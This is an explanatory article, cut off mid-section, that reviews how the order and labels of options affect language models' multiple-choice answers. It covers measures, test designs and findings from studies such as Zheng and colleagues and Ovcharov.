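# How the order of options affects large language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning

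## What is option-order sensitivity, and how is it measured?

Option-order sensitivity is any change in a language model's answers or accuracy caused only by reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. Language models often choose a different option when the order changes, whereas a person who knows that a radiator gives off heat will pick "heat" wherever it appears in the list.

Option-order sensitivity matters mostly because multiple-choice tests are a standard way of measuring what models know. The best known is MMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer on MMLU to the first position. The accuracy of Llama-30B, an open model of that time, rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. When every correct answer was last, its accuracy fell to 41.2%.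 GPT-3.5-turbo scored 14 points higher than Llama-30B in the original order, but scored lower, 65.3% to 68.2%, when every correct answer was first. Recent models are less sensitive to order, but the effect remains. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on models answering without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4.

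An option's position is its place in the list, and its label is the letter or number beside it. In an ordinary test, each position always has the same label (the first option is always A), so it takes special experiments to vary one without the other.

### How a model turns a question into a letter

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To ask it a multiple-choice question, a tester writes a prompt with the question, then the options on separate lines with a letter before each, and finally the word "Answer:". The next token should be one of the letters. With an open model, the tester can look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D, rescale them to sum to one, and take the most probable letter as the model's answer without having the model generate any text.

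The rescaling hides how much probability the model gave to tokens other than the four answer letters. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, put 78.7% of its next-token probability on the four letters. Rounding the model's weights to 3 bits each reduced that share to 35.3%. The recorded "answer" is then the most likely of the four letters, even though the model would probably have written something else.

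Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so testers read the answer letter from the text the model writes. Zheng and colleagues took the first token that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote, with the temperature set to 0 so that the model always picked its most likely token. Both methods count as direct answering because the model answers without writing any reasoning first.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". The model then writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program searches the text for the final letter. Developers train reasoning models to produce long reasoning without such an instruction. In both cases, the model writes text after reading the options and before answering, and that text may discuss the options one by one. A preference measured under direct answering may therefore differ in size, or even direction, when the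 model reasons first.

### One question in four orders

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a small example of most of what the measures have to capture. They asked Phi-3-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters, a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order. The model correctly answered A.

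Rotating a list of four options moves the last option to the top and every other option down one place, so each option appears once in each position across four orders. When the list was rotated this way, the model answered A every time, whichever option was there.

| Options shown as A, B, C, D | Probability of the option at A | Probability of "heat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical, heat, light, solar | 0.56 | 0.44 | electrical |
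| solar, electrical, heat, light | 0.56 | 0.44 | solar |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | 0.68 | 0.32 | light |

The two probabilities in each row sum to one, so the other two options get almost no probability. "Light" gets 0.68 when it is listed first but almost nothing when it is third or fourth, while "Heat" gets about a third or more in every position. The model's answers reflect both some knowledge of radiators and a bias toward A, and the bias is slightly stronger on this question. A tester who ran only the original order would have marked the question correct and missed the effect of order.

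How much a model relies on an option's content rather than its position can change when the model is compressed. Khan and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and it chose "flashlights and extra batteries" in all four rotations of the options. After they rounded its weights to 4 bits, it answered A in all four and was right only once. They selected this question using a rule that picks out such cases, so it doesn't show how common they are.

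### The measures

Suppose a test has ten questions with four options each, and a model answers every question under all four rotations of the options, for 40 answers in total. It gets six questions right in every order. On one question, it picks the same wrong option in every order. On two questions, it always answers A, whichever option is there. On the last question, it answers correctly unless the correct option is at D, in which case it answers A.

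| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the correct answer stands here | 90% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Share of all 40 answers that fall here | 42.5% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |

The upper row shows *accuracy by position of the correct answer*. When the correct answers are all at A, the model gets nine questions right: the six it always gets right, the two on which it always answers A, and the last one. The lower row shows the *selection rate by position*. A model that ignored order would choose each position a quarter of the time. This model has an early preference, meaning it tends to choose options near the start of the list regardless of their content. A late preference is the same tendency toward options near the end.

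Selection rates can be measured without an answer key, but equal rates across positions do not prove that order has no effect. If the model always answered D to one of the two radiator-like questions, the rates in the lower row would be much closer to equal, but the answers would change just as often. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) states formally that a model that ignores order has no positional bias, but that a model without positional bias may still be sensitive to order.

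The *spread*, as Li and colleagues use the term, is the gap between a model's scores at the best and worst positions, here 90 minus 60, or 30 points. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, uses the same word for the gap between the highest and lowest scores over three runs, one with the options in their original order and two with them shuffled at random. A model that always chose A would have a spread of 100 points under Li and colleagues' design. It would have hardly any spread in *Medmarks*, because random shuffling distributes the correct answers across all positions, so the model would score about the same in every run.

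Zheng and colleagues introduced the *standard deviation of recalls*. The recall of A is the share of questions with correct answer A that the model answers correctly. If each question is asked once with its correct answer in each position, the four recalls are the upper row of the table. Their mean is 72.5%, and their standard deviation is 10.9 points. This measure uses all four positions, while the spread uses only two. Zheng and colleagues preferred it to counting how often a model gives each answer, because those counts depend on the answer key. If A is correct on 40% of a test's questions, a perfect model answers A 40% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had a standard deviation of 5.5 points on MMLU.

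The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the content of the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. In the invented test it is three in ten, or 30%. The letter doesn't matter, so a model that picks A in all four orders has flipped, and a model that follows "heat" from A to B has not. Ok and colleagues count this way. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) instead measure the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. Four orders make six pairs per question, or 60 pairs across the ten questions. The answers differ on all six pairs for each of the two radiator-like questions and on three pairs for the other question that flipped, which gives 15 of 60, or 25%.

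The two ways of counting can give very different rates for the same model. For Qwen3-0.6B, Khan and colleagues found different answers in 42% of the pairs of orders they compared, but 77% of the questions changed answer under at least one of eight orders. Independent random guesses among four options would differ in 75% of pairs. Comparing flip rates from different papers may therefore mean very little without checking how each was counted.

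*Worst-case accuracy* is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every order tried. Here it is 60%, the same as the accuracy at D, but it is usually lower than the accuracy at any single position because the model misses different questions at different positions. Liu and colleagues measured it for ten "decision models", which return a probability for each option in one pass and serve as components of larger systems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options, these models' worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than their average accuracy.

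A model can have a flip rate of zero and still be inaccurate, because a question doesn't count as a flip if the model picks the same wrong answer in every order. How unevenly a model selects the option positions depends on both how often its answers flip and which positions the flipped answers favor, and a remedy can change one without changing the other.

### Why one fixed order is not enough

When the options appear in only one order, a model may correctly answer A because it knows the answer or because it tends to choose A, and the score can't distinguish the two. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models only the four answer options from questions in a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the question text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance, but it answered A on 92% of the items. A was correct on 29% of all items, so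 this habit alone would give a score of 28.7%.

Moving the correct answer through all the positions gives a test for this that needs almost no assumptions. Suppose a model's choice does not depend on what the options say. It reaches for position 1 at some rate q₁, for position 2 at a rate q₂, and so on up to position K, the last. Since it always chooses something, the rates sum to one. Now put every correct answer at position 1. The model is right exactly when it reaches for position 1, so its accuracy is q₁. With every correct answer at position 2 its accuracy is q₂, and likewise for the rest. The K accuracies are therefore the K selection rates, and they too must sum to one:

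accuracy₁ + accuracy₂ + … + accuracy_K = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K = 1

Suppose a model ignores the content and picks A 70% of the time and B, C and D 10% of the time each. It will score 70% when the correct answer is A and 10% when it is B, C or D. These four scores sum to 1 and average 25%, which is chance, and the same holds however strong the model's preference for one letter. Any sum above 1, beyond sampling error, must therefore come from the model's use of the content. The sum is 2.9 in the invented test and would be 4 for a perfect model.

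Ovcharov applied the test to three models on 400 of the examination items, again without the question. Amazon's Nova Pro reached a sum of 1.085, and its mean accuracy of 27.1% was not distinguishable from chance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly preferred later options. It chose the last option 45% of the time and the first less than 8%, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the correct answer was at A to 65.0% when it was at D. Its sum was still 1.427, so it was also using some information in the options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly and reached 2.009. Claude had the largest position preference, but GPT-5.6 made the most use of the options' content, and testing a single order would not have separated these two effects.

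### Choosing the orders

A tester can cover both orders of a two-option question by asking it twice and swapping the options the second time. When there are more options, a single swap puts each one in at most two positions, so the tester needs a balanced set of orders, in which every option appears equally often in every position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which tests models that grade answers by choosing a score from a list, uses a set in which each score appears exactly twice in each position.

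Rotations give a balanced set with the fewest orders, K for a question with K options. However, the options keep their neighbours, so "light" follows "heat" in every rotation except the one that puts "heat" last and "light" first. A Latin square is any grid of K orders in which every option occurs once in each row and once in each column. The rotations are one Latin square among many, and a randomly drawn one breaks up the neighbours without adding orders. Liu and colleagues draw a new one for each question. Full permutation means running every possible order, 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten, so testers use it only on short lists.

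Li and colleagues put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, and so on. This balances the position of the correct option only. The design is sound for measuring accuracy by position, but less so for selection rates, because the placement of the wrong options can skew them.

Testing only a few orders misses some flips. Ok and colleagues ran eight open models on four-option questions in all 24 orders. The flip rate averaged 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orders. About one in ten questions that held steady under rotation flipped under another balanced set of four orders. A flip rate measured on only some of the orders is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, and a worst-case accuracy measured that way is an upper bound. Using only rotations barely changed how models ranked by flip rate, so rotations are good enough for comparing models, but they are weaker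 evidence that a particular answer would stay the same in other orders.

The rest of the prompt also affects the measured sensitivity. Testers often put a few solved examples before the question, and these have their own order. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's spread under direct answering was 1.6 points with no examples and 10.1 points with five examples from a widely used set.

### When an effect can be detected

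A model may change its answer for reasons unrelated to option order. An open model that always picks the most likely token should give the same answer to the same prompt, but commercial models often don't, even at fixed settings. Repeating the questions in the same order shows how much answers vary without reordering, which can then be compared with the variation across orders. *Medmarks* made this comparison for Grok 4 on a small set of medical questions. The variation in its score was 0.11 across orders and 0.02 across reruns of one order, so order clearly affected the score.

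Ok and colleagues compared how often three OpenAI models changed their answers to 535 MMLU questions when the option order was repeated and when it was changed. GPT-6.1-sol changed 1.7% of its answers with the same order and 1.6% with a different one. For GPT-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6-luna changed its answers measurably more often with a different order, at 21.0% compared with 16.8%. Its flip rate over four rotations was 34.2%, but much of that would have occurred without any reordering.

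Sample size also limits what a test of order sensitivity can show. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, found no significant change in accuracy for any model when it shuffled the options of one exam. But the exam had only 77 questions, so this is weak evidence that order has no effect. The study therefore also used 1,037 older questions and an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than some margin. For GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data ruled out a difference of more than two points in every section.

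That is better evidence, but comparing an original order with a random shuffle will not reveal a position preference if the correct answers are spread over the letters both times. The small models in the study changed 25–30% of their answers, with about as many going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The authors took this symmetry as a sign of random variation, but a model that always answered A would produce it too. The study's stronger evidence against a fixed preference comes from a separate check, which found that the letters the models chose did not differ significantly from an even distribution.

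*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) found statistically detectable position bias only where a model's accuracy on a subject was between roughly 60% and 95%. Tamba tested every order of each question's options on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 through their APIs, and registered predictions before seeing half of the data. The study used questions from five MMLU subjects and took 24,000 calls, which would be 50 questions per subject for each model if Tamba divided them evenly. Within the 60–95% range, some lower-tier models lost accuracy steadily as the correct answer moved from A to D, while others lost accuracy only when it was at D. Tamba attributes the steady decline to processing load and the drop at D to ambiguous content, but these patterns alone don't establish the causes. Every frontier model scores above this range on standard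 MMLU, and Tamba advises treating a missing signal there as "not measurable, not unbiased".

The upper edge of the band follows largely from arithmetic. A question that flips must be answered wrongly in at least one of its K orders, so the flip rate can be no higher than K × (1 − accuracy), as Ok and colleagues show. With four options, up to 40% of questions could flip at 90% accuracy, but only 8% could at 98%. At 98%, the spread also cannot exceed 8 points, or four questions in a sample of 50, even if every error occurs at one position. The exact cut-off at 95% is less general, since smaller effects are detectable in larger samples.

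A model's preference for a letter or position is also less likely to change its answer to an easy question. Ok and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two leading options in the original order and found that answers tended to flip when those probabilities were close. In a random pair of one question that flips and one that does not, the one that flips has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. A model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.99 may have the same pull toward A as Phi-3-mini and still choose "heat" in every order.

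The lower limit of 60% accuracy is harder to accept as a general rule. Tamba argues that when accuracy is low, processing load hides the differences between subjects. But some of the strongest preferences for certain positions on record come from models with low accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured how far the distribution of chosen positions was from an even one, on a scale with a maximum of 0.75 for four options. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.15 with 49% accuracy, and after 4-bit rounding it scored 0.53 with 35% accuracy. The 60% limit probably reflects the four models and five subjects Tamba used.

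Researchers can look for a hidden preference in a strong model by using questions that are hard for it or by weakening the evidence it has to go on. Ovcharov's experiment hid the question, and under those conditions Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a 53-point difference between first and last place. Finding out whether a preference of that size affects the model's ordinary answers would require harder questions with the text visible.

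## When a model answers at once, does it favour a place in the list or a letter?

When models answer directly, they favour both positions and labels. Which of the two has more influence varies by model, as does the particular position or label favoured. The earliest studies of option order mostly measured how much reordering could change a score, without trying to separate the two preferences.

### The 13-to-85-point gaps

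Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and InstructGPT. They used five sets of questions: three-option logic puzzles, four-option questions from three MMLU subjects, and five-option commonsense questions from CSQA. Each model answered every question with its options in ten random orders, or in all six possible orders when there were three options. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. In a later version with the same title, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) added Llama-2-13b, an open model, and the largest gap rose to 85 points.

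| Questions | GPT-4 | InstructGPT | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (3 options) | 84–97% | 25–99% | 22–88% |
| CSQA (5 options) | 72–95% | 48–91% | 33–88% |
| Professional law (4 options) | 53–78% | 24–74% | 11–77% |
| High school chemistry (4 options) | 48–90% | 16–83% | 8–86% |
| Abstract algebra (4 options) | 27–80% | 2–72% | 0–85% |

One of the CSQA questions was "Where would I not want a fox?" GPT-4 correctly chose "hen house" when it was option A. When "hen house" was option E, GPT-4 chose "outside bedroom window", which was option D both times.

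Pezeshkpour and Hruschka picked the best and worst order for each question separately, knowing the correct answer. The upper figure in the table is the share of questions the model got right under at least one of the orders tried. The lower figure is the share it got right under all of them, which is the worst-case accuracy described earlier. Shuffling a test twice and comparing the two scores would not produce gaps this large.

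This way of choosing orders turns ordinary variation into a very large gap. Take a model that guesses at random among four options. Its chance of being right at least once in ten orders is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

and its chance of being right all ten times is about one in a million. The gap is 94 points, wider than any in the table, and the model has no preference for any position. A model that always answers A would also have an expected gap of 94 points, because each random order puts the correct option at A a quarter of the time. So the gap cannot distinguish guessing from a strong preference.

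Even good models can show a gap between the share of questions they get right in every order and the share they get right in at least one. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly in each of ten orders, independently of the others. It would get only 35% of questions right in all ten orders and practically all of them right in at least one. That gap is 65 points, although the model's accuracy in any single order would stay near 90%. GPT-4's gaps are smaller because real answers to the same question are much less independent. Trying more orders can widen the gap but never narrow it.

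Two results from the same paper support this. Moving only the correct option, instead of choosing among whole orders, cut the gap by more than half on every set of questions. The probability GPT-4 gave its chosen answer also varied little by position. The averages for each position had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point on three of the five sets, and about three points on algebra and chemistry, where C was slightly favoured and A slightly disfavoured. On the law questions, then, choosing the order could move GPT-4's score between 53% and 78%, even though the model had almost no overall preference for a position.

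Adding solved examples to the prompt helped little. With five of them, InstructGPT's accuracy on the logic puzzles still ranged from 17% to 96%.

### The two leading options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's more durable finding is that reordering matters mainly when a model considers two options about equally likely. They asked each model to rank the options from most to least probable, then kept only the top two, in their original order. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed on CSQA (84.2%, compared with 84.3% on the full list) and law (65.3%, compared with 66.1%), but it fell from 71.9% to 65.5% on chemistry.

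The authors took the mostly stable scores as evidence of positional bias between the top two options. That inference is weak because deleting options a model would never choose should leave its accuracy unchanged whether or not order matters.

Their placement test is better evidence. They put the correct option and its strongest rival in chosen positions, kept the other options in order, and compared each arrangement with its reverse. The differences were largest when the two were at or near opposite ends of the list, where this single swap reproduced 20% to 72% of the original gap, depending on the model and the questions. When they kept the two next to each other and reordered the rest, the remaining gap was 1% to 38% of the original. Part of that reduction was guaranteed, because fixing two options leaves fewer orders to choose from.

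The two models also had opposite preferences, even though they came from the same company, so a tester could not have inferred one's preference from the other's. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose an option over its rival when the option was at A and the rival at E. InstructGPT was most likely to do so when the option was at E and the rival at A.

### Smaller effects in recent models

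Recent figures are much lower, partly because researchers now count differently and partly because the models are better. For example, Li and colleagues measured spreads of under 10 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

*Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, on three small sets of questions, using every rotation of the options. The model's answer changed between rotations on 0.9% of 106 questions about the sentiment of a text, 2.4% of 82 questions about hardware failures, and none of 58 questions about support tickets. Its average accuracy was between 96.6% and 99.4%.

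Another language model wrote the questions and then answered them without seeing its intended answers. Khan and L discarded every question on which the two answers disagreed. The questions they kept were easy, because this filter removes the uncertain ones, where order matters most.

But high accuracy alone does not explain the low flip rates. The hardware questions had five options, so by the bound given earlier, K × (1 − accuracy), up to 17% of them could have flipped, but only two of the 82 did. Most of Gemma's errors must have been the same in every order. Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters, flipped on 31.7% of the same questions, so option order can have a much larger effect on them.

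### The favoured position differs between models

In the MMLU test where Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to the same position, Llama-30B did best when the correct answers were at A. GPT-3.5-turbo did best at C, with 74.2% accuracy. Falcon-40B also did best at C, but the version trained to follow instructions did best at D, with 69.1% accuracy compared with 38.3% at A. Even models of different sizes trained on the same data showed no consistent pattern, so the preference probably does not just copy how often each letter is correct in the training text. The preference could also change when the prompt included five solved examples, as when Llama-30B went from choosing C too rarely to choosing it too often.

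Another approach is to give the model options that have no meaning. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) sent models a thousand "null prompts", which told the model to pick one option and then listed random letters as the options. Any uneven pattern in the choices must come from something other than meaning.

| Model | Favoured position, four options | Favoured position, five options |
|---|---|---|
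| GPT-4o mini | first | first |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | first | first |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | first | first |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | first | fourth or last |
| Claude 3 Haiku | last, also third | fourth or last |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | last, also third | middle |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also leaned towards the middle when there were five options. Jeong and colleagues compare these results to the serial position effect in human memory, in which people recall the first and last items of a list best. The comparison is loose, because people recall both ends of the same list well, whereas most of these models favoured one end and two favoured neither. Adding one option moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference from the start of the list towards the end, so a model's preference is not fixed.

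A preference measured on empty prompts may not hold for real questions either. GPT-3.5 favoured the first of four random strings, but on 1,000 MMLU questions with correct answers spread evenly across the options, Zheng and colleagues found that it chose A 22.5% of the time and C 32.3%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, which could explain some of the difference.

On real questions, some models lost much more accuracy than others when the correct answer was in a position they didn't favour. Jeong and colleagues moved the correct answers on MMLU to the position each model had chosen least often. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Llama 3 8B lost about 6 points, Gemini 1.5 Flash lost about 3, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 2.

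The widest recent comparison is Ovcharov's options-only test, based on the Ukrainian judges' examination, which covered 19 models and up to 8,128 questions. The table shows the share of answers each letter received from eight of the models.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 0% | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 28% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12% | 24% | 29% | 35% |
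| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 59% | 29% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 44% | 22% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 20% | 30% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| *Correct answers* | 29% | 25% | 24% | 22% |

Models from the same developer again differ sharply. The only common pattern is that most models avoid A. Fourteen of the 19 chose it 17% of the time or less, although it was correct more often than any other letter. This is evidence against the idea that language models normally prefer early options.

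The table is limited evidence about direct answering. Hiding the question leaves the model with little information, so these preferences are probably much stronger than they would be on the full examination. Some of the models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.6, also reason before they answer. Because each item appeared in one order with the usual labels, the figures for A could reflect a preference for either the letter or the first position.

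### Separating the letter from the place

To tell a preference for a place from a preference for a letter, a tester has to print the labels out of their normal order. With two options, this gives four prompts. The table shows how two simple models would answer the fox question, one that always picks the first option and one that always answers A.

| Options as printed | Always takes the first | Always answers A |
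|---|---|---|
| A. hen house, B. bedroom window | hen house | hen house |
| A. bedroom window, B. hen house | bedroom window | bedroom window |
| B. hen house, A. bedroom window | hen house | bedroom window |
| B. bedroom window, A. hen house | bedroom window | hen house |

Ordinary reordering uses only the first two rows, where the two models are identical. They come apart in the last two.

Zheng and colleagues made the first large attempt to separate the effects of place and letter. They tested 20 models from the Llama, Vicuna, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families on MMLU, CSQA and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions). They hypothesised that a model gives some letters more probability than others before the content of the options has any influence. They called this token bias, referred to here as label preference.

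Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels in one experiment, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter could then appear in any position, so position could no longer explain an uneven pattern across letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the standard deviation of recalls on MMLU changed little, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. In another experiment, they removed the labels and had the model answer with the text of an option. The standard deviation fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 0.6 on ARC-Challenge. They concluded that label preference was a main cause of the unevenness, while position preference existed but was irregular. Their correction method, PriDe, estimates and removes the combined effect of the two preferences, so it does not have to separate them.

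This case is strong for GPT-3.5-turbo but weaker for the 20 models as a group. On MMLU, their standard deviations averaged 12.4 points with labels and about 6 without, so roughly half of the unevenness remained after the labels were removed. Some of that remainder is sampling noise, but the models differ from one another by more than noise alone can explain.

| Model, on MMLU | With labels | Without labels |
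|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 |

Llama-13B seems to have mostly favoured particular letters. In Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, most of the bias remained without the letters. Llama-2-13B became more uneven without them, and its measured unevenness on ARC-Challenge rose from 6.0 to 11.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

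Removing the labels also changes how an open model's answer is determined. With letters, the answer is the most probable letter. Without them, the researchers computed how probable the model found the full text of each option, adjusted for length, and took the highest. This usually lowered accuracy, by an average of 2 points on MMLU and 7 on CSQA. Some of the fall in unevenness may come from the new scoring method. This objection applies less to GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote out its chosen option, but that is only one model.

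Jeong and colleagues also removed labels on MMLU and got mixed results. They used KL divergence to measure how far each model's choices were from an even spread, where zero means perfectly even. Claude 3 Haiku's figure roughly halved, from 0.0191 to 0.0101. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure hardly changed, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 0.0004 to 0.0011, though both began close to zero.

When they removed the labels and also shuffled the options, the accuracy of all four models fell to between 23% and 26%. This result should not count as evidence of a preference for places or letters, because a fault in matching unlabelled answers to the shuffled key would also produce chance-level accuracy. The paper interprets the scores as the models' real knowledge once bias is gone, which is very hard to believe, since Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored 84.6% without labels, and shuffling alone left GPT-3.5 Turbo and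 Claude 3 Haiku near their usual scores.

### How labels act inside a model

In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) kept the options in place and changed only their labels, testing five open models with A to D, 1 to 4, i to iv, and x1 to x4. Accuracy differed by about 10 points on average between the best and worst set of labels. Mistral-7B showed the largest difference, on a set of reading questions, scoring 80.4% with A to D and 54.5% with Roman numerals. Larger models were less affected. Llama-2-70B's MMLU scores, for example, stayed within about 2 points of each other across the label sets.

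The authors then looked for the parts of Llama-2-7B responsible. They examined its attention heads, small components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. Their method, called path patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with one set of labels and record what every head produces.
2. Run it on the same question with another set of labels.
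3. Repeat the first run, but replace the output of one head with its output from the second run and hold the other heads fixed.
4. Measure how much the score for the correct answer changes, and repeat for every head.

If swapping a single head's output changes the score a lot, that head carries much of the effect of the labels. Only a few heads changed the score this much, nearly all in layers 15 to 25. The two with the largest effects attended mostly to the label tokens and very little to the text of the question or options. At the point where the model gives its answer, one of them attended most strongly to the label the model went on to choose. Heads with weaker effects spread their attention over the content.

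Yang and colleagues tested this by setting the 32 most influential heads to zero. MMLU accuracy with Roman numerals rose from 25.5%, about chance, to 32.5%. Accuracy with A to D fell slightly, from 36.5% to 34.5%. The difference between the best and worst label sets shrank from about 14 points to 6. So these heads contribute to the effect, but they also help the model answer correctly when the labels are familiar.

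These experiments show that changing the labels can change a model's answers even when the options stay in the same positions, but they don't show that the model prefers a particular letter. The score of 25.5% with Roman numerals suggests instead that Llama-2-7B could not reliably connect "iii" with the text beside it. Testing whether a model prefers A to B requires comparing letters within one set, as Zheng and colleagues did by shuffling the labels.

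### Evidence that position comes first

Ovcharov reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Zheng and colleagues, using the judges' examination. Ovcharov relabelled the options of 400 items with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, and again hid the question. If the models preferred particular letter tokens, changing the labels should have changed the preference.

| Model and position | A–D | Cyrillic letters | 1–4 |
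|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, last | 41.5% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| Nova Pro, first | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.2% |

Claude's avoidance of the first position did not depend on the labels. Its preference for the last position fell by about 10 points when digits replaced Latin letters, but it never disappeared. Ovcharov describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second". When the correct answer moved through all four positions, the spread was 53 points for Claude, 18 for Nova Pro and 8.5 for GPT-5.6. Changing the labels moved no model's overall accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

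This is good evidence against a preference tied to the token "A" or "D". It is weaker evidence for a preference about position, because the labels always stayed in sequence, so the first option was always labelled A, 1 or the first letter of the Cyrillic alphabet. A model that avoided the first label of any series would give the same answers as one that avoided the first position. Telling these apart requires labels printed out of order, as in the last two rows of the fox table.

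Ovcharov and Zheng and colleagues therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zheng and colleagues tested older models with the question visible, and several of those models kept a clear preference after the letters were removed. Ovcharov's figures are for two newer models with the question hidden. Neither study supports a rule for all models, so a claim that one cause dominates needs to specify the model.

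Khan and L compared the two preferences in one model, Laya. They gave it lists in which every option had the same description, and they assigned letters to positions at random. They measured each preference as the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. With 12 options, this share was 0.22 for position and 0.13 for letters. With three options, both were about 0.06.

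They then trained two versions of Laya on the same examples. One read the options in sequence as usual. In the other, every option began at the same position number, and the model could not compare the text of one option with another. With 12 identical options, the position preference was 0.11 in the first version and 0.02 in the second, while the letter preference was almost the same in both, at 0.07 and 0.06. Removing information about position can therefore reduce the position preference with little effect on the letter preference. The result does not show how the two preferences combine in a model that generates text, because Laya scores each option directly and never writes a letter.

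### Choices with no right answer

*Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) reports factorial experiments on choices with no right answer, in which order and labels varied independently. Such a design gives each item each place and each label equally often, so a preference for a place can be measured separately from a preference for a label.

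The size of such a preference is easy to misread. Imagine a model that has to say which of two items is more similar to a third, and that picks the first one 63% of the time, where a model that ignored order would pick it 50% of the time. Suppose it judged most pairs by their content and took the first item on the rest. It would choose the first item on half of the pairs it judged, so the share *s* on which it ignored content satisfies

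0.5 × (1 − s) + s = 0.63

which gives *s* = 0.26. On this simple account, order decided about a quarter of the choices. That does not mean that a model would get a quarter of its examination answers from their order, or lose 13 points of accuracy. Two items can be about equally similar to a third, and then even a small pull towards the first place settles the choice. A question with a key usually has one option with much more support than the others, and the same pull leaves the answer unchanged.

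Testers also detect the bias differently in the two kinds of task. When a question has an answer key, they can move the correct answer and see whether accuracy changes. A similarity judgement has no correct answer, and either choice looks reasonable on its own, so they can detect the preference only by asking again with the items swapped. Many practical uses of language models also lack an answer key, such as choosing the better of two drafts, where a first-place share as high as 63% could change which draft wins.

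## Why would checking candidates one at a time favour the earlier ones?

Checking candidates in list order favours the earlier ones if the model can stop at the first candidate that passes and wrong candidates sometimes pass. The model then chooses the correct candidate only if every wrong one above it fails, and the lower the correct candidate is in the list, the more wrong ones there are above it.

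One suggested reason why wrong options pass is hallucination. A model asked whether an option is right may write a fluent but false argument for it, and then accept the option because of that argument. Together, these steps are still only a hypothesis about why models favour earlier options. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments with other aims, and some of it counts against the hypothesis.

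### Three procedures that people call sequential

When a model answers directly, it processes the prompt in a single pass, in which each token can draw only on the text before it. The model processes every option before it produces an answer letter, so it cannot stop at an option that looks right.

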